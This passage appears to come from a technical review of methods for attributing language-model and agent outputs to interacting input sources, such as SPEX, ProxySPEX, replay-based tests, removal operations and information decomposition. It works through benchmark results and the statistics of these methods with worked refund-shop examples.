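ProxySPEX also measures interactions in the trees, which may differ from those in the model. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) address this with ProxySHAP in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*. They extract interactions from the trees with a faster method, then correct the result by adding estimates of the interactions in the part of the model's output that the trees failed to predict. They report lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets.

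The correction has limited use for long contexts because its noise grows with the number of sources and the size of the groups. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 sources. With 30 or more, the number of runs should be much larger than nᵏ⁻¹, where n is the number of sources and k is the largest group size. Testing triples among 128 sentences would therefore take many more than 16,384 runs, so a tester with 7,168 runs would have to rely on the trees alone.

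### Tests on questions and reviews

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three datasets. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and each sentence is a source. DROP questions require operations such as counting or sorting the facts in a paragraph, and each word is a source. The third dataset consists of movie reviews, which the model classifies as positive or negative, and each word is again a source. The researchers used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for both sets of questions and a version of DistilBERT, a small text classifier, for the reviews. They removed a source by replacing it with a placeholder for an unknown word.

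They measured *faithfulness* as R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the surrogate predicts on 10,000 new random masks per input. A perfect surrogate scores 1. The table gives averages for selected input lengths. A dash means there were too many groups for the other interaction methods to list.

| Dataset | Number of sources | Best single-source method | Best other interaction method | SPEX |
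|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 8–15 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reviews | 64–127 | 0.66 | – | 0.87 |
| Reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | – | 0.71 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP | 256–511 | 0.44 | – | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA | 16–31 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.53 | – | 0.63 |

The short HotpotQA questions are the best evidence that interactions matter. On these, an additive surrogate predicts 38% of the variation, while SPEX predicts 87%. On medium-length questions, listing every pair or triple works slightly better than SPEX, but SPEX still works when listing them is impossible.

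On the longest HotpotQA questions, SPEX scores 0.63, only 0.10 more than the additive surrogate, and leaves more than a third of the variation unexplained. The unexplained part must come from combinations that SPEX didn't find or didn't estimate well. We can't tell from the score whether it comes from many small effects or from some large ones that the search missed, so a combination's absence from the list doesn't prove that the answer didn't need it.

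Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with SPEX and with LASSO, the method that fits the linear surrogate. They used reviews and DROP paragraphs of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA questions with 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned photographs with 60 to 85 sources. The sources for the photographs were image patches and caption words, so an interaction could include both. On average, ProxySPEX was about 15–25% more faithful than LASSO. LASSO soon stopped improving as the number of runs increased, while ProxySPEX kept improving. SPEX was competitive with LASSO only at the larger numbers of runs.

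Both papers also include a removal test. The surrogate predicts which few sources would change the output most if removed together, and the tester then removes them and measures the actual change. On HotpotQA and DROP inputs with 32 to 63 sources, removing SPEX's choices had a larger effect than removing those of any other method. Removing ProxySPEX's choices had over 20% more effect than removing LASSO's. This test is more relevant to an auditor than R² because it starts from the full input, whereas R² is measured on random masks that each hide about half of the sentences. If an answer needs three particular sentences, only one random mask in eight keeps all three.

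### Recovering the sentences that people marked

In HotpotQA, annotators marked the sentences needed for each answer. A model may not have used those same sentences, but the labels allow a direct comparison between methods. Kang and colleagues took the ten strongest interactions from each method and calculated the share of sentences in each interaction that annotators had marked. They compared SPEX with two indices limited to groups of three, since no question needed more than three sentences. SPEX had the highest average share at every number of runs, and it came close to its best result with relatively few runs.

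Two sentences from a group of three that annotators marked get a perfect score on this measure. The score therefore shows that SPEX's interactions consist mostly of relevant sentences, but not that SPEX found the complete combination. The paper gives one example of a complete recovery, in a context of 128 sentences, where the strongest three-sentence interaction contained exactly the three sentences that annotators had marked. No other method that scores triples could run at this length, so the result can't be compared with another method's.

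Kang and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on an altered trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. Shapley values attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever".

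Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* that replacing "trolley" with synonyms such as "tram" made little difference, but replacing all four words reduced the failure rate to nearly zero. This is good evidence that the four words contained the cause. It doesn't prove a four-way interaction, because they don't report results for replacing only two or three of the words.

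Negative interactions can reveal inputs that carry overlapping information. Kang and colleagues divided a photograph of a dog with a basketball into 48 cells, blurred different combinations of cells, and measured how likely the model LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B was to repeat its original description. Cells showing the dog interacted positively with cells showing the ball, while cells showing different parts of the dog interacted negatively with each other. The description depends on both objects, but one part of the dog can partly substitute for another.

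All the language models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, and the 2026 summary adds no newer ones. For HotpotQA and DROP, the main text of *ProxySPEX* lists 8-billion-parameter Llama models, while its appendix lists the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2, all from 2024.

Other work from 2026 only partly fills this gap. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* compares ProxySPEX with a simpler method for finding important attention heads, components inside the model, but again on Llama 3.1. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* tests a different method on eight Gemma 3 models, which are newer. Thies and colleagues show an example on SigLIP-2, a newer model that compares images with text, but they use their own method, ProxySHAP. There appears to be no published test of SPEX or ProxySPEX on a current language model, so we don't know whether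 interactions in current models are as sparse as in older ones.

### When a strong combination has no strong parts

The evidence for hierarchy comes from 20 movie reviews and 20 captioned images. Butler and colleagues ran SPEX on each until its faithfulness exceeded 0.9, then took the largest coefficients. For each combination, they calculated the share of its subsets with exactly one source fewer that were also among the largest. This share averaged above 80%.

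This average includes single sources, which inflates it. The only immediate subset of a single source is the empty set, whose coefficient is the model's average output. That coefficient is usually large, so single sources nearly always score 100%. If half of the list were single sources, an overall average of 80% would mean that actual combinations averaged only 60%.

In a second, more convincing measurement, Butler and colleagues checked whether each combination could be built up one source at a time, with a large coefficient at every step, and nearly all of them could. But the models were DistilBERT and CLIP, neither of which writes answers, and the researchers didn't repeat the measurement on HotpotQA.

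Fourier coefficients can form a hierarchy even when the smaller combinations have no effect by themselves. In the tree example, neither the policy nor the record had any effect alone, yet each had a coefficient as large as the pair's, because a Fourier coefficient averages over all the masks. The record is present in half of them, and in those masks adding the policy changes the answer. An answer that needs all of several sources therefore always produces a perfect hierarchy, which is why decision trees can find that combination.

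The same is true when either source is sufficient:

v = ¾ − ¼ (policy) − ¼ (record) − ¼ (pair).

The single-source coefficients are the same as before, and only the sign of the pair's coefficient has changed.

The exception is XOR. Suppose the model gives an answer when exactly one of two passages is present, but not with both or neither. Then

v = ½ − ½ (pair),

and neither passage has a coefficient of its own. Splitting a tree on either passage leaves an average of ½ on both sides, so the split doesn't improve the prediction. Among 128 sentences, the training procedure has no more reason to pick one of these two than any irrelevant sentence. If it picks one by chance, the next split can reveal the other, but it may never do so. SPEX doesn't have this problem, because it decodes the pair without first looking for its parts.

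Butler and colleagues confirmed the weakness in a simulation. They built value functions from ten random groups of five sources, with no coefficients for smaller groups, and the boosted trees performed poorly on these functions.

Something close to an XOR can occur in ordinary text. In the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", hiding "never" turns the model's judgement from positive to negative. Hiding "fails" would probably do the same, but hiding both removes the negation. The effects don't cancel exactly, since Kang and colleagues found that single-source methods gave both words positive scores, so a tree would have a single-word effect to start from.

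Retrieved documents are less likely to cause trouble. The XOR here concerns which passages are *present*, whereas the one in the section on information decomposition concerned what the sources *contain*. Suppose an agent has to determine whether two records differ. It answers correctly with probability 1 when it has both records and ½ in the other three cases, where it can only guess. As a function of which records are present, this probability is an AND plus a constant, which trees can find.

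A tester who is worried about XOR can check every pair without running the model again. With the random masks that ProxySPEX uses, the tester can estimate any Fourier coefficient directly by averaging the outputs with the right signs. With 7,168 masks, the standard error is about 1.2% of the output's standard deviation. In a pure XOR, the pair's coefficient is as large as the standard deviation, so it would be obvious even among 8,128 pairs. The tester can also check all 341,376 triples this way, but there are about 265 million groups of five, so SPEX's coded masks are more attractive for groups of that size.

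Low degree may be the less safe assumption for agents. Tasks in the simulated bank need an average of 18.6 documents. If an answer really requires that many, a random mask keeps all of them about once in 400,000 runs, so 7,168 runs would almost certainly not produce the answer. Neither method could then find the combination, no matter how sparse the value function is. For such a task, a tester would learn more by starting from the full input and changing one or a few documents at a time.

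## The view that joint dependence is what changes when a run is repeated

What an agent reads first affects what it looks for next, so a source can determine the answer without containing any part of it. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) describes an agent that had to name the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. Its first search returned a passage identifying the governor as Linda Lingle. The agent then searched for her name and found her party in another passage.

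If a tester masks the first passage in the final prompt, the answer should barely change, because the second passage still gives the party. But without the first passage, the agent wouldn't have known whose party to look up, and the second passage might never have reached the prompt. Masking a finished prompt can't reveal this kind of dependence, so the rerun approach uses *replay*, in which the tester returns the agent to a saved point, changes one or more sources, and lets it continue. Two sources are jointly needed if changing them together has an effect that isn't explained by the effects of changing each one separately.

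Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters. They ran an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 HotpotQA questions, deleted each document it had read, one at a time, and replayed the rest of the run. They scored each document by combining the resulting changes in the answer, the quality of the next search, and the number of turns. They compared this score with the document's static usefulness, which is how much it helped a separate reader that saw only the question and that document. They used the reader's answer with no document as the baseline, so documents got no credit for what the reader already knew. Over 23,322 observations, the two scores had a correlation of −0.026.

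This evidence is weaker than it seems. The static score hardly varied, since only 3.3% of observations showed any improvement in the reader's answer. The researchers acknowledge this, and they found a similar correlation when they used search-engine scores instead. But the replay score may be mostly noise. Deleting a document made the final answer slightly better on average, and the changes ranged widely in both directions. If small changes to the prompt alter the agent's later choices regardless of what the deleted document contained, the replay score will correlate with almost nothing. The researchers made the agent's choices as repeatable as they could, but they report no reruns with all the documents in place, so we can't tell how much of the variation comes from the documents.

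They also found that names which distinguish relevant documents from irrelevant ones appeared in the agent's next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant documents. This supports the Lingle explanation more directly, but they don't report excluding names already in the question.

### Five ways to take a source away

A *removal operation* is the way a tester takes a source away. The choice of operation matters for masking as well as replay, because each one tests something different.

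| Operation | Question it answers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | What would happen if the source had never arrived? | Later text changes position, and the model may fall back on parametric knowledge |
| Mask tokens | What would happen if the source's words were hidden but their places remained? | The model may not have learned that the placeholder means missing text |
| Blocked attention | What would happen if the model couldn't read the source's tokens? | The hidden tokens still take up space, and other text may carry their content |
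| Calibrated noise | What would happen if the source's vectors had a normal scale but no content? | The vectors may not resemble any real input |
| Substitution | What would happen if the source contained something else? | The result depends on the alternative, which may conflict with other sources |

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words with a mask token and claims that this avoids unnatural inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this for most language models. The model in that study was trained extensively to fill in masked text, so it learned to treat a mask as missing information. Models that write one token after another have no such training. The study makes this point about padding tokens and vectors of zeros, but it applies to any placeholder that a model hasn't learned to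 treat as missing information.

Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTrace*, measured how much a placeholder can lower the probability of a model's answer. They hid one random passage from a set of 15 passages and images, then recalculated the probability of the model's original answer. Replacing the passage with blank tokens reduced the log-probability by 0.03 nats per token, which multiplies a typical token's probability by 0.97. Replacing every token's vector with the same average vector reduced it by 1.70 nats per token, which multiplies the probability by 0.18. This second reduction was the same regardless of the passage, so it reflected the strange input and not the role of the text. With video and audio, the choice between an empty placeholder and an average vector made little difference.

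This kind of damage can create a false interaction. Suppose neither of two passages matters, but hiding either one lowers the answer's score by 1.70 nats, and hiding the second as well lowers it no further. The interaction is then 0 + 1.70 + 1.70 − 1.70 = 1.70 nats, and the answer appears to depend on both passages together. If the two drops add up instead, the interaction is correctly zero. A tester can check for this by hiding pairs of irrelevant passages, which should show no interaction.

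Blocking attention to a source leaves every other token in its place. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses this method because deletion moves the later tokens and requires tokenizing the text again. But when Goodall and colleagues switched from deletion to blocked attention on student essays, mean synergy changed from positive to negative, which they attributed to the space the hidden text still occupied. If the tester blocks attention only while the model writes its answer, later parts of the prompt may still contain traces of the source, because the model processed them with the source visible.

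Calibrated noise, which Xiu and colleagues used on vision-language models, matches the average and spread of real vectors in each dimension. This should make it a less unusual input than one vector repeated hundreds of times, but it doesn't reproduce how the dimensions vary together in real text. A prediction made from noise may still reflect how the model responds to unusual input rather than a lack of information. The tester should repeat the test with several samples of noise, because any one sample may push the model towards a particular answer.

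Deletion is the most natural choice for an agent, since searches sometimes return nothing. Its main weakness is that it shows no dependence when the agent already knows the answer, even if the agent would have followed a source that contradicted it. Substitution can detect this dependence. The tester changes the refund window from 30 days to 10 and checks whether the verdict changes.

The substitute has to be plausible and different enough that it could change the answer. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces a step in an agent's written reasoning with one that contradicts it, then reruns everything after that step. A direct contradiction is a strong test, but the agent may respond to the conflict with its other information rather than to the new step itself.

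With two sources, the choice of alternatives can decide whether an interaction appears, even when the agent uses the same rule throughout. In this example, the original policy allows refunds within 30 days, and the parcel arrived 12 days ago. If the alternatives are a 10-day window and a delivery 40 days ago, only the original pair leads to a refund, so the interaction is 1. If they are a 60-day window and a delivery 70 days ago, the verdict depends only on the delivery date, so the interaction is 0. A tester should therefore use several alternatives, including some on each side of the point where the verdict changes.

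### Four runs for two sources

To test two sources by replay, the tester saves the agent's state before either source arrives and prepares a changed version of each source. The agent then continues from that state under four conditions: both sources original, only the first changed, only the second changed, and both changed. The tester repeats each condition many times, records how often the agent gives the answer in question, and calculates the interaction from the four rates.

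The change should apply to the tool and not just to one of its outputs. An agent that receives an empty order record may call the order system again and get the real one. The test has then removed nothing, and the answer can stay the same even though the agent needed the record. *TRACER* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied a data-analysis agent whose old tool outputs had to be shortened to save space. With two of the three shortening methods, most of the simple rules for how much to keep increased total token use by 3–24%, because the agent called tools again to recover what it had lost. A tester who wants to know whether the agent can recover should allow these calls but record them.

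The condition with both sources unchanged also needs new runs. The original run isn't a fair baseline because the tester probably chose it for its outcome, and another attempt might have ended differently. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) shows how often this happens. The benchmark tests whether a model can repair a failed agent run by replacing one action. Its control, called a *paired placebo*, replays the agent's own action from the same point. The success rate of these replays is subtracted from that of the repaired runs.

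Before the main test, the researchers replayed 143 runs five times each with nothing changed. Of the 65 runs that had originally succeeded, 24 failed at least two of the five replays. Of the 78 that had originally failed, 16 succeeded at least twice, although the researchers had selected tasks on which the agent failed repeatedly. Without the placebo, a tester could easily mistake such changes in outcome for the effect of a source.

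Replay also requires an environment the tester can restore. Canale and Soulis use a simulated shop, repeat every recorded action up to the chosen point, and check that each result matches the original. Replay is harder with a live website or a tool that pays out real money. *CausalFlow* (2026), which looks for the steps that caused an agent to fail, reruns programming and maths tasks but has a language model predict the outcome of changed browsing tasks. Such a prediction may be useful, but it doesn't measure what the agent would do.

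### Direct and total effects

Suppose the order record also names the product, and the agent needs that name to find the right policy. Deleting the record from the final prompt leaves the policy in place, so the probability of "refund allowed" falls from 0.95 to 0.55, as in the table with four conditions. Deleting it earlier and replaying the run also stops the agent from finding the policy, so the probability falls to 0.50.

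The *direct effect* of the record, with later steps held fixed, is 0.40. Its *total effect*, with later steps replayed, is 0.45. The remaining 0.05 is the *indirect effect*, which comes from the search that the record made possible. If Y(x, m) is the probability of the answer with source x and later steps m, and 1 and 0 mark the original and changed versions, then

total effect = Y(1, m₁) − Y(0, m₀)

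direct effect = Y(1, m₁) − Y(0, m₁)

indirect effect = Y(0, m₁) − Y(0, m₀),

where m₁ and m₀ are the later steps that follow from each version. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total. Researchers use the same idea to study a model's internal states. In the method that *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) describes, they corrupt the input, restore one internal state from the normal run, and measure how much of the original answer's probability returns. That recovery is the indirect effect through the restored state.

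The choice between direct and total effects also changes the interaction. With later steps fixed, the refund table gives 0.30. In a full replay, an agent without the record never finds the policy, so the condition with only the policy becomes the same as the condition with neither source. The interaction is then

0.95 − 0.50 − 0.60 + 0.50 = 0.35.

The joint dependence is larger because the policy no longer has any effect by itself. The agent's final step hasn't changed. The extra 0.05 comes from needing one source to find the other, while the original 0.30 comes from needing both to decide.

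Direct effects are more useful to a developer who suspects that the agent reads both sources but fails to combine them, while total effects are more useful to an auditor who wants to know whether the refund depended on both sources. Direct effects are harder to interpret when the tester replaces a source instead of deleting it. If the new record names a different product, the fixed history shows an agent that read about headphones and then searched for the laptop policy. The agent may react to this inconsistency rather than to the record itself.

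Total effects have the opposite problem, because they include everything that happens later, even chance. The full replay may also contain fewer distinct conditions than the tester intended, as it did here. Running both versions is more informative than running one, because the difference between them shows how much of the joint dependence comes from the search.

### How many runs the interaction needs

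A masking test can calculate the probability of a fixed answer directly, but a replay test has to estimate each rate from a limited number of runs. If the true rate is p and the tester makes n independent runs, the variance of the estimate is p(1 − p)/n, which is at most 1/(4n). The interaction combines four independent rates, so their variances add up:

standard error = √[Σ p(1 − p)/n] ≤ √[4 × 1/(4n)] = 1/√n.

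The standard error is therefore at most 0.14 with 50 runs per condition and 0.05 with 400. The larger test takes 1,600 runs to measure one interaction on one task.

For the refund probabilities, the standard error is slightly lower, at about 0.89/√n. With 50 runs per condition, a measured interaction of 0.30 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 to 0.55. The interaction would probably be positive, but it could be small or large. The tester would need about 600 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.10.

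Measuring the effect of one source takes fewer runs than measuring an interaction. With n runs per condition, the difference between two rates has a standard error of at most 1/√(2n). An interaction between two sources has twice as many conditions and needs twice as many runs in each for the same precision. A test with three sources has eight conditions, and the worst-case standard error of the three-way interaction is √(2/n), or 0.07 with 400 runs per condition. Most testers therefore cannot measure small interactions among many sources.

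One way to reduce the number of runs needed is to use the same random seeds in all four conditions, so that some of the chance variation cancels. This works best when the runs remain similar, because once a changed source leads the agent to call a different tool, the same random numbers no longer apply to the same decisions.

The second is to average over tasks. Canale and Soulis used five runs per condition on each of 62 failures. A four-condition test of that size could have a standard error of 0.45 for a single task, but at most 0.06 for the average over those tasks. However, the average doesn't measure the interaction in any one task. If two tools complement each other in half of the tasks and duplicate each other in the rest, the average interaction could be zero even though the tools interact in every task.

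### Two replay methods and what they vary

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a method for finding the step that caused an agent to fail. The method can replace an action, a tool's output, or part of the history, but it attributes a failure by *resampling* a step. It restores the agent's state just before the step, lets the same model choose again, and continues to the end. Repeating this many times shows how much more often the agent would have avoided the failure.

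Resampling an early step also resamples everything after it, so even an irrelevant early step can appear to matter if a crucial decision comes later. Shah therefore blames the latest step with an effect clearly different from zero. This rule is reasonable when a single decision caused the failure. If a failure required two bad decisions, the rule picks out only the second, because changing it would still have prevented the failure.

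Shah uses Shapley values for such cases. The method keeps some steps as they were, resamples the others, and records how often the failure occurs. In a synthetic test, a failure occurred only if two steps both went wrong. The method gave those two steps scores of 0.44 and 0.45, which add up to 0.89 and should add up to 0.91. It gave an irrelevant third step a score of about zero.

This method varies steps jointly but reports only one score per step. The figure of 0.91 implies that a resampled step goes wrong 30% of the time, so the failure rates are 1 with both steps kept, 0.30 with either kept, and 0.09 with neither. The interaction is 1 − 0.30 − 0.30 + 0.09 = 0.49. As in the refund example, the Shapley scores don't show this interaction. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, credits the method with detecting redundancy and synergy, but Shah claims only that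 it divides credit between interacting steps.

The steps in this test are also decisions rather than sources. Resampling the decision to issue a refund shows whether the agent might have decided differently after reading the same order record, but not what it would have done with a different record. A tester could find that out with the operation that replaces a tool's output, and could combine two such replacements in the four-run design. Shah's validation covers only synthetic models with known causes, not real tools with side effects.

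Lin and colleagues test tool outputs in an agent that is based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and used by a large e-commerce company. Their system, TRACER, decides how much of each tool output to keep when the context becomes too long. A small model predicts how many extra tokens and repeated tool calls will result from shortening an output. To check the predictions, the researchers restored saved states and ran the agent twice from each. One run used the lengths TRACER chose, and the other restored one tool's output in full but kept the rest shortened. They repeated each comparison with three paired random seeds.

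The predicted and measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.66. The predictions had the right sign 84% of the time and identified 82% of the three outputs with the largest effects. This is good evidence that a model can learn which outputs would raise later cost if they were lost. Each measured effect came from only three pairs of runs, so noise may have lowered the correlation. However, these are effects on later cost, not on whether the agent gave the same answer.

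The check also changes only one tool at a time, so it doesn't measure interactions. Suppose the agent has to repeat its work unless it has both a table's column names and the query result in full. If both are shortened, restoring only one would save nothing, so neither would appear to matter. The prediction model includes all the tools together and could in principle represent this interaction, but testing it would require a run with both outputs restored.

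### Tracing content without changing anything

Replay takes a lot of computation, and an auditor may have only a log. In *Atomic Information Flow*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead trace content from tool outputs to the response. A language model divides the tool outputs and the response into short, self-contained facts, then matches each fact in the response with the tool facts that appear to support it. A tool's contribution is the share of the response that matches its outputs.

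When the answer was correct, the matched sources agreed fairly well with human labels, with F1 scores of 82.2% on HotpotQA and 76.5% on MuSiQue. Asking the same model to write an answer with citations gave 81.9% and 70.9%, so tracing was about equal on HotpotQA and clearly better on MuSiQue. Tracing was also better on MS MARCO (54.2% against 49.1%) but worse on Wiki Multihop QA (78.4% against 84.5%).

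A match shows that a tool output supports the response, but not that the response depended on it. The method can match one fact in the response with several tools, but the match looks the same whether the tools repeat each other or the response combines their outputs. In the refund case, the statement that a refund is allowed may not match either source, because the policy gives a time limit and the record gives a date.

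Gao and colleagues test only the links from tools to the response, and leave the reasons for tool calls to future work. The passage that identified Linda Lingle would therefore get credit only if the final answer mentioned her, even though it made the second search possible.

They did run one experiment that removed sources. They trained a small model to predict which outputs would contribute to the response, and gave GPT-4.1 only those. On HotpotQA, this removed 87.5% of the tokens and reduced accuracy from 91.6% to 82.7%. On MuSiQue, accuracy fell much further, from 70.7% to 36.8%. The matched content is therefore often enough to answer the simpler questions. The MuSiQue result doesn't show whether the tracing missed necessary sources or the small model failed to predict them.

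### When two actions count as the same

Replaying a run produces new text, so the tester has to decide which outcomes count as the same. This is easy with multiple-choice answers, but an agent can approve a refund in many different ways. It may also issue the refund through a tool without saying so.

Comparing the exact words doesn't solve the problem. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, give an example from a text game. When the agent meets a bear, option 2 is to hide, but when it meets a lion, option 2 is to confront it. An agent that chooses option 2 both times produces the same token but acts in opposite ways. Pona and colleagues therefore assign each action to a category that reflects its meaning in context, such as "cautious" or "courageous". Experts can define the categories, or a language model can propose them. They warn that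 categories can be too coarse, which hides important differences, or too fine, which makes the results hard to interpret.

The choice of categories can even reverse the sign of an interaction. Suppose the refund agent always gives a full refund when it has both sources, offers store credit when it has only one, and asks for more information when it has neither. If the target is a full refund, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1, and the agent needs both sources. If the target is any form of compensation, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and either source is sufficient. Each result is correct for its own target, so the tester should define the target before seeing the runs.

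If a judge assigns the wrong category to 10% of outcomes in every condition, the expected interaction shrinks by a fifth, from 0.30 to 0.24 in the refund example, and more runs won't correct this. The problem is worse if the error rate differs between conditions. For example, a judge that can see the changed policy may read an ambiguous reply as a refusal only in the runs where the policy forbids a refund. That could create an interaction even if the agent ignored both sources, so the judge should see the agent's reply and actions without knowing which sources the tester changed.

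## What a single score of joint dependence should count

Testers who agree on the sources, the target and the removal operation can still reach opposite conclusions about the same system. One may subtract redundancy from synergy while another reports the two separately. They may also disagree about whether to score one answer or average over many, and whether to measure changes in a probability or in its logarithm.

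### Subtracting redundancy from synergy

Information decomposition and interaction scoring give the same number when the value function is mutual information. With no sources there is no information, so the interaction between two sources is

I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y) + 0.

The whole-minus-sum score equals synergy minus redundancy. For the AND rule in the shop, it is 0.5 − 0.311 = 0.189 bits. Mages and Rohner (2024), in *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality*, derive the same relation for measures of inequality, which can show how far region and industry together account for differences between companies. They conclude that the interaction used in game theory can't separate synergy from redundancy.

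The subtraction can hide both effects completely. Suppose a customer returns a phone case to a shop. The order record and the warehouse report both include whether the customer is a member. The record also includes the colour ordered, red or blue, and the report includes the colour sent. The agent's reply states whether the customer is a member and whether the shop sent the wrong colour. Membership and the two colours are independent, and each is equally likely to take either of its two values.

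Either source alone is enough to determine the membership, so there is 1 bit of redundancy. The colour check is an XOR, which adds 1 bit of synergy. Each source alone gives 1 bit about the reply and the two together give 2, so the score is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. The three redundancy measures described earlier all give 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy.

The form that copied out the refund window and the age of the order also got 1 bit from each source and 2 bits from both together. A score calculated from these three amounts alone can't distinguish the form from the phone case, even though nothing in the form requires combining the sources. Bertschinger's measure can distinguish them, because it uses the full distribution of the sources and the target.

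Masking doesn't help if the tester scores the reply as a whole. In either example, an agent that guesses whatever it can't read will be right with probability 0.25 with neither source, 0.5 with one and 1 with both. But the tester can score the two parts of the phone-case reply separately. The agent gets the membership right with probability 0.5 with neither source and 1 in the other three conditions, so the interaction is −0.5. It gets the colour check right with probability 1 with both sources and 0.5 otherwise, so the interaction is +0.5. Scoring the parts separately works only when the tester knows how to divide the reply.

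The same cancellation occurs when researchers measure variance instead of information. In *INSTASHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) remove an input by averaging the model's output over its likely values given the remaining inputs. Suppose the output is x + y, where each input has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.5. The output's variance is 3. Because each input helps predict the other, x and y are each credited with 2.25. The interaction is the remainder, 3 − 4.5 = −1.5, although the model only adds its inputs. If the model also multiplied x by y, a large enough product term would bring the interaction to zero. Enouen and Liu warn that these signed terms conflate synergy with redundancy.

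A net score is still right for some decisions. If a company can license two databases, each priced at what it is worth alone, the net score shows whether they are worth more together than they cost, but not whether any answer needed both.

### Credit for redundant sources

Shapley values mix the two effects differently. With mutual information as the value function, a source's Shapley value is the average of the information it gives alone and the information lost by removing it.

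| Quantity | What it contains | Two identical 1-bit sources |
|---|---|---|
| Information from the source alone | Unique + redundancy | 1 each |
| Information lost by removing it | Unique + synergy | 0 each |
| Shapley value | Unique + half of redundancy + half of synergy | ½ each |

*Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (You, 2026) uses the same case to prove that a positive Shapley value doesn't mean a contributor is needed. The contributors are whole models, two of which always give the same output, and a system containing either or both scores 1. By symmetry and efficiency, each model's Shapley value is ½, yet the operator could retire either one without losing anything.

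As an alternative, the researcher You proposes finding the weighted mixture of the other models that best imitates the model under test, then measuring what the mixture fails to reproduce. This residual is zero if the model is a copy of another. In a simulation with a dominant model, a clone of it and a niche specialist, Shapley values gave the clone high credit and the specialist little, while the residual was near zero for the clone and largest for the specialist.

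The defence of Shapley values, which You accepts, is that they are meant to share a reward fairly. If two publishers supply the same fact, it is reasonable to pay each half, and it would be absurd to pay them nothing because the answer could have done without either one. But it is a mistake to treat these payments as evidence that the answer needed both publishers.

Removing one source at a time has the opposite weakness, because two copies of the same source both score zero. You's residual is also zero for each copy when the other is available, so an operator should remove one model at a time and measure again after each removal.

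Enouen and Liu prove more generally that Shapley values are fully reliable only for models with no interactions, because they divide every interaction equally among the inputs involved. As a check, they suggest training an additive model on the same task. If it is as accurate as the original model, Shapley values are generally trustworthy for that task. If it is much less accurate, interactions probably matter and single scores will hide them.

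### A signed score for choosing retrievers

In *Revisiting RAG Retrievers*, Zheng, Kalaev and colleagues (2026) use a net score to compare 13 retrievers, the programs that choose which passages a language model reads. They sampled 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. For every candidate passage, they measured how likely a language model was to give the known answer after reading that passage alone, and gave extra weight to passages that annotators had marked. These scores are the target, and the retrievers' own scores for the same passages are the sources.

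For each pair of retrievers, they calculated

I(Y;Xᵢ) − I(Y;Xᵢ|Xⱼ),

which is redundancy minus synergy, so a positive value means net redundancy, the reverse of the convention used here. They converted this into a distance, exp(−score), and drew a map. Retrievers that search a graph of linked entities lay close together, while BM25, an older method that matches words, lay further away.

Zheng and colleagues interpret BM25's distance from the other retrievers as evidence that it complements them, but distance alone is a weak sign of that. Redundancy can't exceed the information from the weaker retriever, so a poor retriever can't be very redundant with any other. A retriever that assigned independent random scores would have a net score of 0 and a distance of 1 from every other retriever, while two identical retrievers with a score of 0.8 would be only 0.45 apart. BM25 had the lowest recall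 on three of the four datasets, so some of its distance may reflect poor performance.

The better evidence is that the best-performing combinations often included BM25 despite its low recall. For someone who already has one retriever, the relevant quantity is what the second adds, I(Y;Xⱼ|Xᵢ), which includes unique information and synergy but not redundancy. Zheng and colleagues also use this quantity, and the net score can't replace it.

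Zheng and colleagues' target scores each passage separately, so a passage that is useful only alongside another may get a low score. They acknowledge this limitation, which matters more for joint dependence. Synergy here means that two retrievers' scores together predict a passage's usefulness unusually well, not that an answer needed two passages.

### One answer or many

Information decomposition can also describe a single answer, as it did for the claims in the student essays. The calculation there used *pointwise mutual information*, divided by the number of tokens. Without that division, the change that a source value x makes to the probability of an outcome y is

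i(x;y) = log₂ [p(y|x) / p(y)].

Averaging it over all cases gives the ordinary mutual information. The next table shows it for the shop where a request fails only if the order is 60 days old and the refund window is 30 days. The four cases are equally common.

| Age of order | Window | Verdict | Age alone | Window alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 30 days | Refused | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
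| 60 days | 90 days | Allowed | −0.585 | 0.415 | 0.415 | +0.585 |
| 20 days | 30 days | Allowed | 0.415 | −0.585 | 0.415 | +0.585 |
| 20 days | 90 days | Allowed | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0.415 | −0.415 |
| Average | | | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | +0.189 |

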